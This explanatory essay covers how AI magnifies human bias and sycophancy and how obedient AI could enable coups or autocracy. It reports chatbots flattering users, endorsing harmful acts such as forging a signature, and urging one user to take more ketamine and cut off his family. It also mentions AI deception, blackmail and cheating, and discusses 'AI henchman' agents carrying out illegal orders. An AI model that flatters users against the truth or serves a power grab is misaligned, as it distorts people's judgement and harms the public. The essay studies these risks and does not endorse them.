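# How AI can magnify human failings, and why controlled AI could still lead to autocracy

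## What does it mean to control AI, and what would control leave unsolved?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to require human thought, such as answering questions, writing programs or recognising faces. Most of the systems now in the news run on an AI model, a very large mathematical function whose settings a developer tunes on text, images and other data until its outputs are useful. A chatbot uses a model to return text, while an AI agent uses the same kind of model to browse the web, run code and send messages as well, and can work on a task for hours. The operator of an AI system is the person or group whose instructions it follows, such as a student or a defence ministry.

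Getting an AI system to follow instructions reliably is harder than it sounds. This effort is called alignment, which means making the system's aims match a chosen target, such as the operator, the law or the public good. Much confusion comes from not saying which target is meant. In *Law-Following AI*, a Fordham Law Review article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) quote the researcher Ajeya Cotra's point that perfect alignment techniques would work just as well for Kim Jong-un, who could train AIs to help him watch and crush dissidents.

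Controlled AI is AI that reliably does what its operators intend, whatever they intend. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) used nearly the same definition, a guarantee that systems "act as intended". He added that nobody yet knew how to give that guarantee, which is still true. Developers might achieve control by training the model well, or by surrounding a model they don't fully trust with monitors and restrictions. The choice of method makes little difference to the political questions.

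Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers on the subject often use a lower threshold. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he describes this as a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Less capable AI may be enough to support autocracy, meaning rule by one person or a small group whom the governed cannot remove or hold to account. A ruler who wants to replace clerks, informers and police analysts needs AI that does their jobs competently and cheaply, and few of those jobs require the ability of a Nobel laureate.

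### Operator, law and public interest

In her dissent in Trump v. United States, the 2024 Supreme Court case on presidential immunity, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president who orders Seal Team Six, a Navy special-operations unit, to assassinate a political rival. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine the same scenario with a unit made up of AI agents.

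Human members of the unit would have a legal duty to refuse, and the threat of prosecution would give them another reason to do so. An AI agent has no liberty or career to lose. If its developer has trained it to follow only its operator, it carries out the order. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call such a system an "AI henchman". In the longer article, O'Keefe and colleagues explain that a good henchman avoids crimes that would do its principal more harm than good, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But that restraint depends entirely on the operator's own risk of punishment, and a president with immunity faces little risk.

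Suppose the developer has trained the agents to follow the law. They stay loyal to the president but refuse an illegal order. Agents trained to serve the public interest would refuse this order too.

Amodei points out that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and piece together the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. If the president asked for that system, the henchman would build it, and so would the law-following agent as long as no statute forbade it. Only an agent aimed at the public interest would have a reason to refuse.

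Even if AI should serve the public interest, somebody has to decide what that is. Alignment researchers call an AI system value-aligned when it keeps to ethical constraints whatever its operator wants, and in practice the developer usually picks those constraints. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 drew racially diverse "1943 German soldiers" and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Google had wanted more variety in the pictures, but many people thought the company's politics were shaping a product meant for everyone.

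The law is a more legitimate standard, since elected legislatures write it, courts interpret it and anyone can look it up. This is the main reason O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law-alignment for AI agents in government, and the argument is persuasive for a working democracy. It is much weaker where the ruler writes the statutes and appoints the judges, because an AI that follows the law would then do nearly the same things as one that follows the ruler.

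The law also has gaps. It places duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan compare telling AIs to follow the law today to telling cows to follow it. They propose a new category of legal actor that has duties but not necessarily rights. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises two further difficulties. Much of criminal law depends on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to software. Legislators also wrote existing rules for humans, so the rules may miss conduct that is harmless from one person but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. Recording what people say on a street corner seems to be an example.

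Most technical alignment work tries to make AI do what its operator wants. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that people could not reliably control AI systems without this kind of alignment, and that researchers generally assume it is easier to achieve than value-alignment. Even the law-following agents they propose would serve their operators first, within the limits of the law. Leading AI companies have begun instructing their systems to obey the law even when a user asks for something else, so today's commercial models are not built to follow every order. But anyone able to train a model can leave that instruction out. If alignment research succeeds at its main goal, people will be able to control AI, and what it does will depend on who its operators are and what they want.

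### Two dangers that need no rebellion

One danger is that AI can magnify the ordinary failings of the people who use it: biased judgement, a weakness for flattery, the loss of skills without practice, and poor reasoning or cooperation in groups. AI magnifies an error or failing if it is larger when people use AI than when they don't. This is a demanding test, because an AI system that merely reproduces a human mistake does not meet it.

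Even a superintelligence that obeyed its operators perfectly could let a few people rule everyone else, because they would no longer need other people's cooperation. This could happen suddenly, through an AI-enabled coup, or gradually, as AI takes over the work that gives ordinary people leverage.

Popular worry about AI usually concerns a machine that turns on its makers. Neither danger requires one. The forum post *Extreme power concentration* quotes a comparison by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, that makes this easy to see for the political case. The familiar argument for an AI takeover has three steps:

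1. Humanity develops superhuman AI.
2. The AI is misaligned and seeks power.
3. It seizes power for itself.

Davidson keeps the opening step and rewrites the others. A small group controls the superhuman AI, and the AI seizes power for the group. Progress on control therefore weakens the argument for a machine takeover and leaves the argument for a human one standing. It may even help the plotters, since an army that might malfunction or turn on its commander is a poor instrument for a coup. (None of this makes unreliable AI a safeguard worth having. It would be a danger to everyone, plotters included.)

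Amplification is a less obvious case, because an AI that flatters its user into a bad decision has arguably failed him and is to that extent misaligned. Bengio sorts harms roughly by who is misaligned with whom. He sees the use of AI as a weapon as a misalignment between the operator and society, and unintended discrimination against women as one between the operator and the AI. A rogue AI is misaligned with both. Flattery is hard to place in this scheme. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan describe an intent-aligned agent as one that generally does what users tell it to do, or what is in their best interests, but the two can differ. If a manager wants to hear that his plan is sound, a sycophantic model that says so gives him what he wanted. Whether the AI was under his control depends on which half of the definition one uses.

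*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on people's control over their own affairs instead of their control over the machine. It defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. An official whose AI system gives him a distorted picture can lose control in this sense even if the system obeys his every command. The paper also argues that control is relative, so one group may have it while another in the same situation has lost it, as with a dictator who has an obedient AI police force and the people it polices. It further argues that people can lose control through AI far less capable than superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

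The political danger depends on operators being able to make very capable AI obey, which *Extreme power concentration* assumes but concedes is "a tall ask". Anyone who thinks superintelligence will escape all human control has little reason to fear a dictator who commands it, since he would be overpowered along with everyone else. But a ruler only needs AI to be more obedient than he could expect soldiers and officials to be, which is a weaker assumption than perfect obedience.

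### Where the idea came from

The historian Yuval Noah Harari's 2018 Atlantic essay, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, raises both worries. Harari argued that people should fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel", not because it might disobey. Twentieth-century dictatorships gathered information and power in one place, where nobody could process the information fast enough to decide well, and this was one reason the Soviet economy lagged far behind the American one. Machine learning improves with the amount of data in one place, so centralization might become an advantage. Harari also warned that a society that invests in AI and neglects the human mind may only "empower the natural stupidity of humans".

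One of Harari's cases involves both worries. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the greeting "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's software mistranslated this as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him on suspicion that he meant to run people over. They released him once they realised the mistake. The software had served as a surveillance tool, and the people who relied on it made the arrest before checking the translation.

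Parts of the essay have aged badly. Harari expected human intelligence to stay far ahead of computers in many fields for at least a few more decades. His confidence in obedience also looks premature, since Amodei lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours AI systems have already shown. Harari's point about obedience is better read as a claim about what would follow if AI did obey, which is how the later writers mostly treat it.

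Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) suggest in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that efforts to prevent AI-enabled terrorism could concentrate power. Governments afraid that terrorists might use AI to design pathogens could put everyone under surveillance and reserve the strongest systems for a trusted minority. This reaction could go too far and produce a lasting totalitarian regime, in which an ever smaller group controls the population without needing millions of willing functionaries. Bengio raised the same problem that year in the Journal of Democracy. If licensing rules allow only a few laboratories to work on the most dangerous systems, he wrote, whoever controls those laboratories may hold far too much power.

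Bengio also linked autocracy to bad judgement. He argued that dictators act on their own reading of events with unwarranted confidence, like a machine-learning system that considers only one interpretation of its data, whereas democratic decision-making weighs many interpretations against one another. He offered no data for this analogy. His main subject in 2023 was rogue AI, but his emphasis had shifted somewhat by December 2025. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists the concentration of power among strong actors as a separate category of catastrophe, alongside destructive chaos from weak actors and the loss of control to rogue AIs.

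Amodei's essay of January 2026 distinguishes most sharply between "misuse for seizing power" and the risk of AI acting on its own aims, treating them as separate problems with separate remedies. He writes that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people carrying out their orders are willing to be, and that an autocracy that relied on AI instead would not have this limit. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have "fingers on the button". Amodei has a stake in this debate, since his company builds the technology, supplies it to US defence and intelligence agencies, and competes with the Chinese developers whose government he ranks as the gravest threat. However, he also lists AI companies among the possible culprits, and in a follow-up, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he asks for autonomous weapons that answer to courts and legislation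 instead of blindly following orders.

These are all essays and arguments, and none of the writers ran an experiment on the question. They all assume that rulers have depended on the cooperation of other people, which is a claim for historians and political scientists to test.

### What exists in December 2026

AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies. As agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. There is no superintelligence yet, and no ruler has an automated army that could hold down a country by itself. Researchers can already test whether AI magnifies human failings by studying people who use today's products. The argument that AI could lead to autocracy mostly concerns systems that don't exist yet, although some of the surveillance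 tools such a regime would use already do. The missing systems may arrive soon. Amodei wrote in June that "powerful AI" is likely if the trend of recent years holds for only another year or two.

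## How does AI turn a small human bias into a larger one?

A bias is an error that leans the same way each time, so it does not cancel out over many judgements. The psychologists Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran the best-known test of whether AI magnifies bias, a series of experiments with 1,401 people reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. The central experiment used pictures of faces.

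Fifty people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array appeared for half a second, and participants then judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended sad and happy photographs in known proportions, so every array had a correct answer, and exactly half were more sad. Participants called 53% of the arrays more sad. The figure was 57% in the first block of trials and 52% after that, which suggests that people were correcting themselves with practice.

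The researchers then trained a neural network, a kind of software that learns patterns from examples, on those 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new arrays, again half of them more sad, it classified 65% as more sad.

Fifty new participants then did the task. Working alone, they called 49.9% of arrays more sad. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. They changed their answer in 33% of the trials where the network disagreed. In a separate test, people who saw nobody else's answer changed theirs in only 4% of trials.

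That much is ordinary deference. The answers people gave before seeing the network's response to the same array are more worrying. They chose "more sad" 56.3% of the time across the session and 61.4% in the last block. They couldn't have been copying a response they hadn't seen, so they had picked up the network's bias. A 3-point bias in one group of people had become 15 points in the network and then, by the end, 11 points in another group who had shown no overall bias while working alone.

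### Why the network exaggerated

Training rewards a network for matching the labels on its example pictures. How much it exaggerates a bias in those labels depends on how much the pictures help it predict them.

Suppose someone labels 100 arrays of faces, 50 sad and 50 happy, and makes only three mistakes, all of them happy arrays labelled as sad. The labels are then 53 sad and 47 happy. A network that classifies every array correctly matches 97 of the labels, while one that always outputs "sad" matches only 53, so training favours classifying by the faces. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on labels like these, its bias was 3 percentage points, the same as in the labels.

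Now suppose the labels still split 53 to 47 but have nothing to do with the faces. A network that answers "sad" 53% of the time, to match the labels, agrees with them about 50% of the time (0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.502). One that always answers "sad" agrees with them 53% of the time. The network therefore does best by always giving the majority answer, which turns a 3-point bias in the labels into a 50-point bias in the network. This happened when the researchers used random labels. People's answers fall in between. The first group's were correct 63% of the time, and the network trained on them had a bias of 15 points.

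Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived a formula for the same effect. In their idealised case, two classes of thing give readings that follow bell curves of equal width. The larger class makes up a share p of all cases. D is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, so a small D means that the readings reveal little about the class. The most accurate classifier possible then over-predicts the larger class by

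B = 1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), with β = −(1/D) ln(p/(1 − p)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With p at 0.53, the best classifier assigns about 53.5% of cases to the larger class when D is 2, 60% when D is 0.5, and 89% when D is 0.1.

This exaggeration can happen even when the program has no fault. The classifier is already as accurate as the evidence allows, so removing the exaggeration means accepting more mistakes. Real data show a similar effect. In a dataset on drug consumption, 78% of the cases belonged to one class, but a simple classifier assigned about 90% to it. Leino and colleagues also found an avoidable kind of bias, which arises when software trained on too few examples relies too heavily on weak clues. In a network that labelled celebrity photographs as attractive or not, removing such clues eliminated 95% of the bias.

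Software can also shrink a bias. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) planted biases in sets of images. They found that classifiers exaggerated these biases mainly when an image's group was easier to recognise than the thing the classifier had to judge. When the group was harder to recognise, the classifiers reduced the bias early in training.

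How much AI amplifies a bias also depends on how the software picks its answer. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) imagine a set of photographs of female healthcare workers, with twice as many nurses as doctors and no clues to which is which. Software that always gives the most likely answer labels every woman a nurse. If it instead samples, giving each answer as often as it occurs in the data, it labels two thirds of them nurses and the bias doesn't grow. Chatbots usually choose their words by sampling, so this effect may be weaker in them, but it could still matter when a user asks for the one best candidate.

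### Would people have done the same to each other?

Glickman and Sharot repeated the face experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty participants studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays. They classified 54.8% of the arrays as more sad, which is not reliably different from the original 53%. Another fifty saw those participants' answers, and their own judgments barely changed.

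The comparison is a little unfair because the people working with the network saw much more lopsided answers than the people working with other people. Two more groups of fifty help separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and the other saw people's answers labeled as an AI's.

| Whose answers participants saw | What the researchers told them | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline | Switched when the other answer disagreed |
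|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (within chance) | 11% |

The label had a large effect on whether people immediately changed their answers. They did so about a third of the time when they were told the other answer came from an AI, even if it came from a person. The bias they later learned depended more on the answers themselves, though the label also contributed over time. Glickman and Sharot suggest that a network's answers are easier to learn from because they are more consistent than a person's.

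In every condition, people ended up no more biased than the source they were learning from. Those who worked with the network finished at 61%, compared with 65% for the network itself. The bias grew when the network learned from people, and people then adopted most of the larger bias.

### A real image generator, and a machine that was right

The researchers also tested a commercial product, Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They asked it for headshots of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold about 44% of these jobs. Fifty participants chose who was most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and sexes. They then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, and chose again. The share of choices that were white men rose from 32% to 38%. In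 a control group of fifty who viewed abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28% to 27%.

This is good evidence that a brief look at AI-generated pictures can shift a stereotype. It is weaker evidence that the shift depended on AI having made the pictures, because no participants saw an equally lopsided set of ordinary photographs. Participants also made their second round of choices right after seeing the pictures, and the researchers did not test how long any of the effects they found lasted.

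Another experiment tested the opposite case. Participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving right, and worked in turn with three simple algorithms: one always correct, one that overestimated by 25 points on average, and one that was erratic but unbiased. The biased algorithm raised participants' estimates by about 2 points, and by 5 in a follow-up where they worked only with that algorithm. The correct algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and by 3.6 points in its own follow-up. The erratic one produced no bias, even though its errors were as large as the biased one's. Participants believed the correct algorithm had influenced them most, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures, the biased one had influenced them just as much.

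People drift towards whatever an AI does consistently, which helps their judgement when the AI is right. When the researchers trained the face network on the true proportions instead of people's answers, it was 96% accurate and had a bias of only 1 point. That training required knowing the true proportions. Employers choosing whom to interview often have no correct answers to train an AI on, only records of earlier human decisions. Those records are noisy and biased, and AI has the most scope to amplify bias when its training data is both.

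### Language models

Glickman and Sharot's main experiments used purpose-built software, whereas most people now encounter AI as a chatbot. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to fit photographs of strangers, first alone and then with what they believed was an AI's advice. Stereotyped advice made their choices more stereotyped than their own baseline. Advice that ran against the stereotype effectively reversed the baseline bias, although its influence spread less readily than that of stereotyped advice. In two of the experiments, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote the advice as a character description built around traits the researchers had picked. The study therefore shows how people respond to a biased language model, but it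 did not measure how biased such models are when nobody has steered them.

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), the psychologists Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue that language models are very biased, often more so than the people whose writing trained them. In one of their examples, models described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly. But when given the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, several models were more likely to assign the speakers of African American English to low-status jobs. Banaji and Lehr had themselves tested another bias, judging character from the shape of a face, with Yash Lothe. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026), they found larger effects in language models than in people for judgements of competence. They caution that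 they had told the models to go by instinct when unsure, and that the result needs confirming under more realistic conditions. Much of this evidence also comes from models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4o.

Hidden bias matters because people seem to resist only the obvious kind. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments by Kyra Wilson and others in which participants worked with a racially biased AI. Participants mirrored the AI's preferences almost exactly when its bias was moderate, and pushed back only when it was extreme. According to *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace AI, these participants chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose the groups equally. In this case, the AI introduced a bias where people had no measurable one to enlarge.

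People can also keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants classified samples in a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI, then went on making its mistakes when they worked alone. The task was easy enough to do well without help, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students who heard that the AI was wrong 20% of the time acquired less of its bias than students who heard that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors also helped, but people who received the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who had no AI.

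### Does the loop keep turning?

Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but they tested only one cycle of it. They did not train a second network on the answers of the people the first one had biased.

Taori and Hashimoto ran many rounds using only software. In each round, they retrained an image-labelling program on a growing collection of images, with the program supplying some of the new labels. One test used photographs of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were women. The first version of the program labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the program supplied four fifths of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. In another test, on pictures of animals and vehicles, the bias grew by less than a percentage point over 90 rounds.

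The difference lay mostly in how much the first version exaggerated the bias. Taori and Hashimoto proved that, under certain assumptions, if people add m new labels in each round and the software adds k, the total growth in bias cannot exceed (m + k)/m times that initial exaggeration. New human labels therefore keep the bias from growing without limit. But the proof assumes that people's judgments stay the same, and in the face experiment they changed. Once the software has shifted its users' judgments, their new labels correct its bias less well.

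Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model in which influence runs both ways. Many users each keep measuring some unknown quantity, with random error. An AI pools their beliefs and reports the result back. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although his own belief is already in it, and so counts the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from his inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats. The group is certain to settle on a false value if

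(number of users) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 0.1 means treating a report as a tenth as precise as it purports to be. With 100 users, the group passes the threshold as soon as both values exceed 0.1.

The basic model may make this look easier than it is, because it holds trust fixed and assumes nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against the effect. Their evidence from real ChatGPT conversations is mixed. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages dropped after some model updates, but over the whole year it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

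*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether people who forecast public events on the website Metaculus had been relying on language models. Three models from different companies made very similar errors there, with a correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If forecasters had been relying on such models, their predictions should have moved in the models' direction. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the predictions did move that way, but no further than the forecasters' ordinary progress towards the truth would explain.

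This is the best evidence against the loop in real use, but it is weak. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models were, so they had little reason to defer to the models. The "after" readings began in February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long and the three models in the comparison did not exist yet.

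Daily use of AI could bias people either less or more than the laboratory experiments did. A participant in the face experiment made hundreds of similar snap judgements with one adviser, while an office worker asks a chatbot about many different things and can look elsewhere. But the office worker may use the chatbot for years, and it adapts to whoever is asking, so a tendency to agree with its user could feed his particular bias back to him. Routine professional work with a single AI tool is probably closest to the experiments. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The researchers believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them.

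## What does flattering AI do to people's judgement?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. The network in the face experiment pushed everyone towards the same answer, "more sad". A sycophantic chatbot pushes each user towards what they already think, so two people on opposite sides of a quarrel can both come away more certain that the other is to blame.

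### How approval turns into flattery

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers then train it to give useful answers, and much of that training has relied on people's opinions of the answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and score any answer. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

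If the people choosing between answers slightly favour those that agree with the user, the reward model learns to do the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier study by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next. A standard reward model assumes that the chance of people preferring answer y to answer z is

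P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where r is an answer's score. Ideal training then multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model would agree with it 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in two out of three comparisons, so its score is higher by ln 2. When β is 1, training doubles the odds of agreement, and the model agrees 33% of the time. When β is 3, training on the same rater preferences multiplies the odds by eight, and the model agrees 67% of the time.

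By the same formula, harder training makes agreement rarer if raters prefer the correction. If the original model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, training has only a very small probability of agreement to multiply.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others. The reward models therefore favoured the correction for most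 of these factual errors, but raters have much less evidence to judge by when a user asks a personal question, such as whether he treated his sister fairly.

Raters might favour answers that agree with the user out of kindness, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the worst feedback will come from users rating answers to their own questions. They did not test this, but something similar had happened at OpenAI the year before.

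In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Before the release, the company's routine tests had looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing it three days after the release. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the user ratings contributed to the problem.

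### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measured how often chatbots flatter people and how the flattery affects them. In one of its cases, described by the technology news site The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to have hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

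The researchers tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human figure was zero because the researchers picked only posts where the forum had judged against the poster. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions they were shown, which included faking a supervisor's signature. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, seems to be in percentage points, because it is close to the average of the three gaps.

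Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. (The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues covered only two of them, with 1,604 people.) In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of this chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to be critical.

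| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, flattered vs criticised | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

All the ratings used a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. One reason may be that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

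Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. In the live chat and the first imagined dispute, they also trusted the flattering model's competence and integrity 6 to 9% more. Many described it as "objective" or "fair".

A friendly tone made no difference to how people judged the dispute. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. In the face experiment, by contrast, people had deferred far more often to answers labelled as an AI's. Perhaps a reply needs less authority to sway people when it tells them they behaved well.

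These experiments don't prove that flattery makes people's judgement worse than it would be without AI, because every participant received either supportive or critical replies. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Some of the difference between the two groups could therefore come from the critical replies making people humbler. It also matters what people would have done without a chatbot, since friends flatter too and strangers on Reddit are a strict standard to compare AI with.

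The live chat is the best guide to ordinary use, and it produced the smallest effects. Nobody knew who was to blame in those conflicts, so some participants who wouldn't apologise may not have owed an apology. The researchers measured people's intentions straight after one conversation and did not follow up on what they did.

### Why a perfect reasoner can still go wrong

A few users have ended up with much stranger beliefs. In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a support group's count of almost 300 such cases. To find out whether this can happen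 only to people who reason badly, the researchers built a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly.

The user in the model wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% confident that they are. In each round she tells the chatbot which answer she leans towards, chosen at random with probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic chatbot reports whichever best supports the answer she has just given, and makes something up if it has to.

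She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a confirming message, this ratio is (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. A message against the claim divides the odds by 1.5, so only the number of confirming messages minus the number of opposing ones matters.

A belief of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Each net message multiplies her odds by 1.5, so eleven bring her to about 87 to 1, just short of 99%, and a twelfth brings her to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. Each step would be correct if the chatbot were impartial, as she assumes. But the more she leans towards an answer, the more often she says so, and the more often the chatbot confirms it. As in the model by Qiu and colleagues, she mistakes her own opinion, repeated by the chatbot, for independent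 evidence.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the simulated user became 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled her, but less often.

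In the simulations, forbidding the chatbot to lie helped but didn't solve the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Suppose vaccines are safe but a user believes they are dangerous. An impartial chatbot gives her misleading evidence 40% of the time and good evidence 60% of the time, so she tends to drift back towards the truth. A truthful sycophant chooses between two pieces of evidence and reports a misleading one whenever it can. The chance that at least one is misleading is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, so she tends to drift further from the truth, even though she never hears a false statement.

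Warning the simulated user about sycophancy also helped. Once warned, she considers both whether vaccines are safe and how often the chatbot is flattering her. If it flatters her nearly all the time, she notices that it agrees with whatever she says and stops giving its messages much weight. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still became falsely certain more often than with an impartial chatbot. Some of the replies are honest, so she is right to learn something from them, but she can't tell which ones.

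With both remedies combined, she was at less risk than an unwarned user, but once 20% of replies were sycophantic she was still at more risk than with an impartial chatbot. Truthful flattery did a warned user more harm than flattery that included lies. The researchers suspect this is because carefully chosen facts are harder to recognise as flattery. They compare it to a result in economics where a prosecutor can win more convictions even from a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling.

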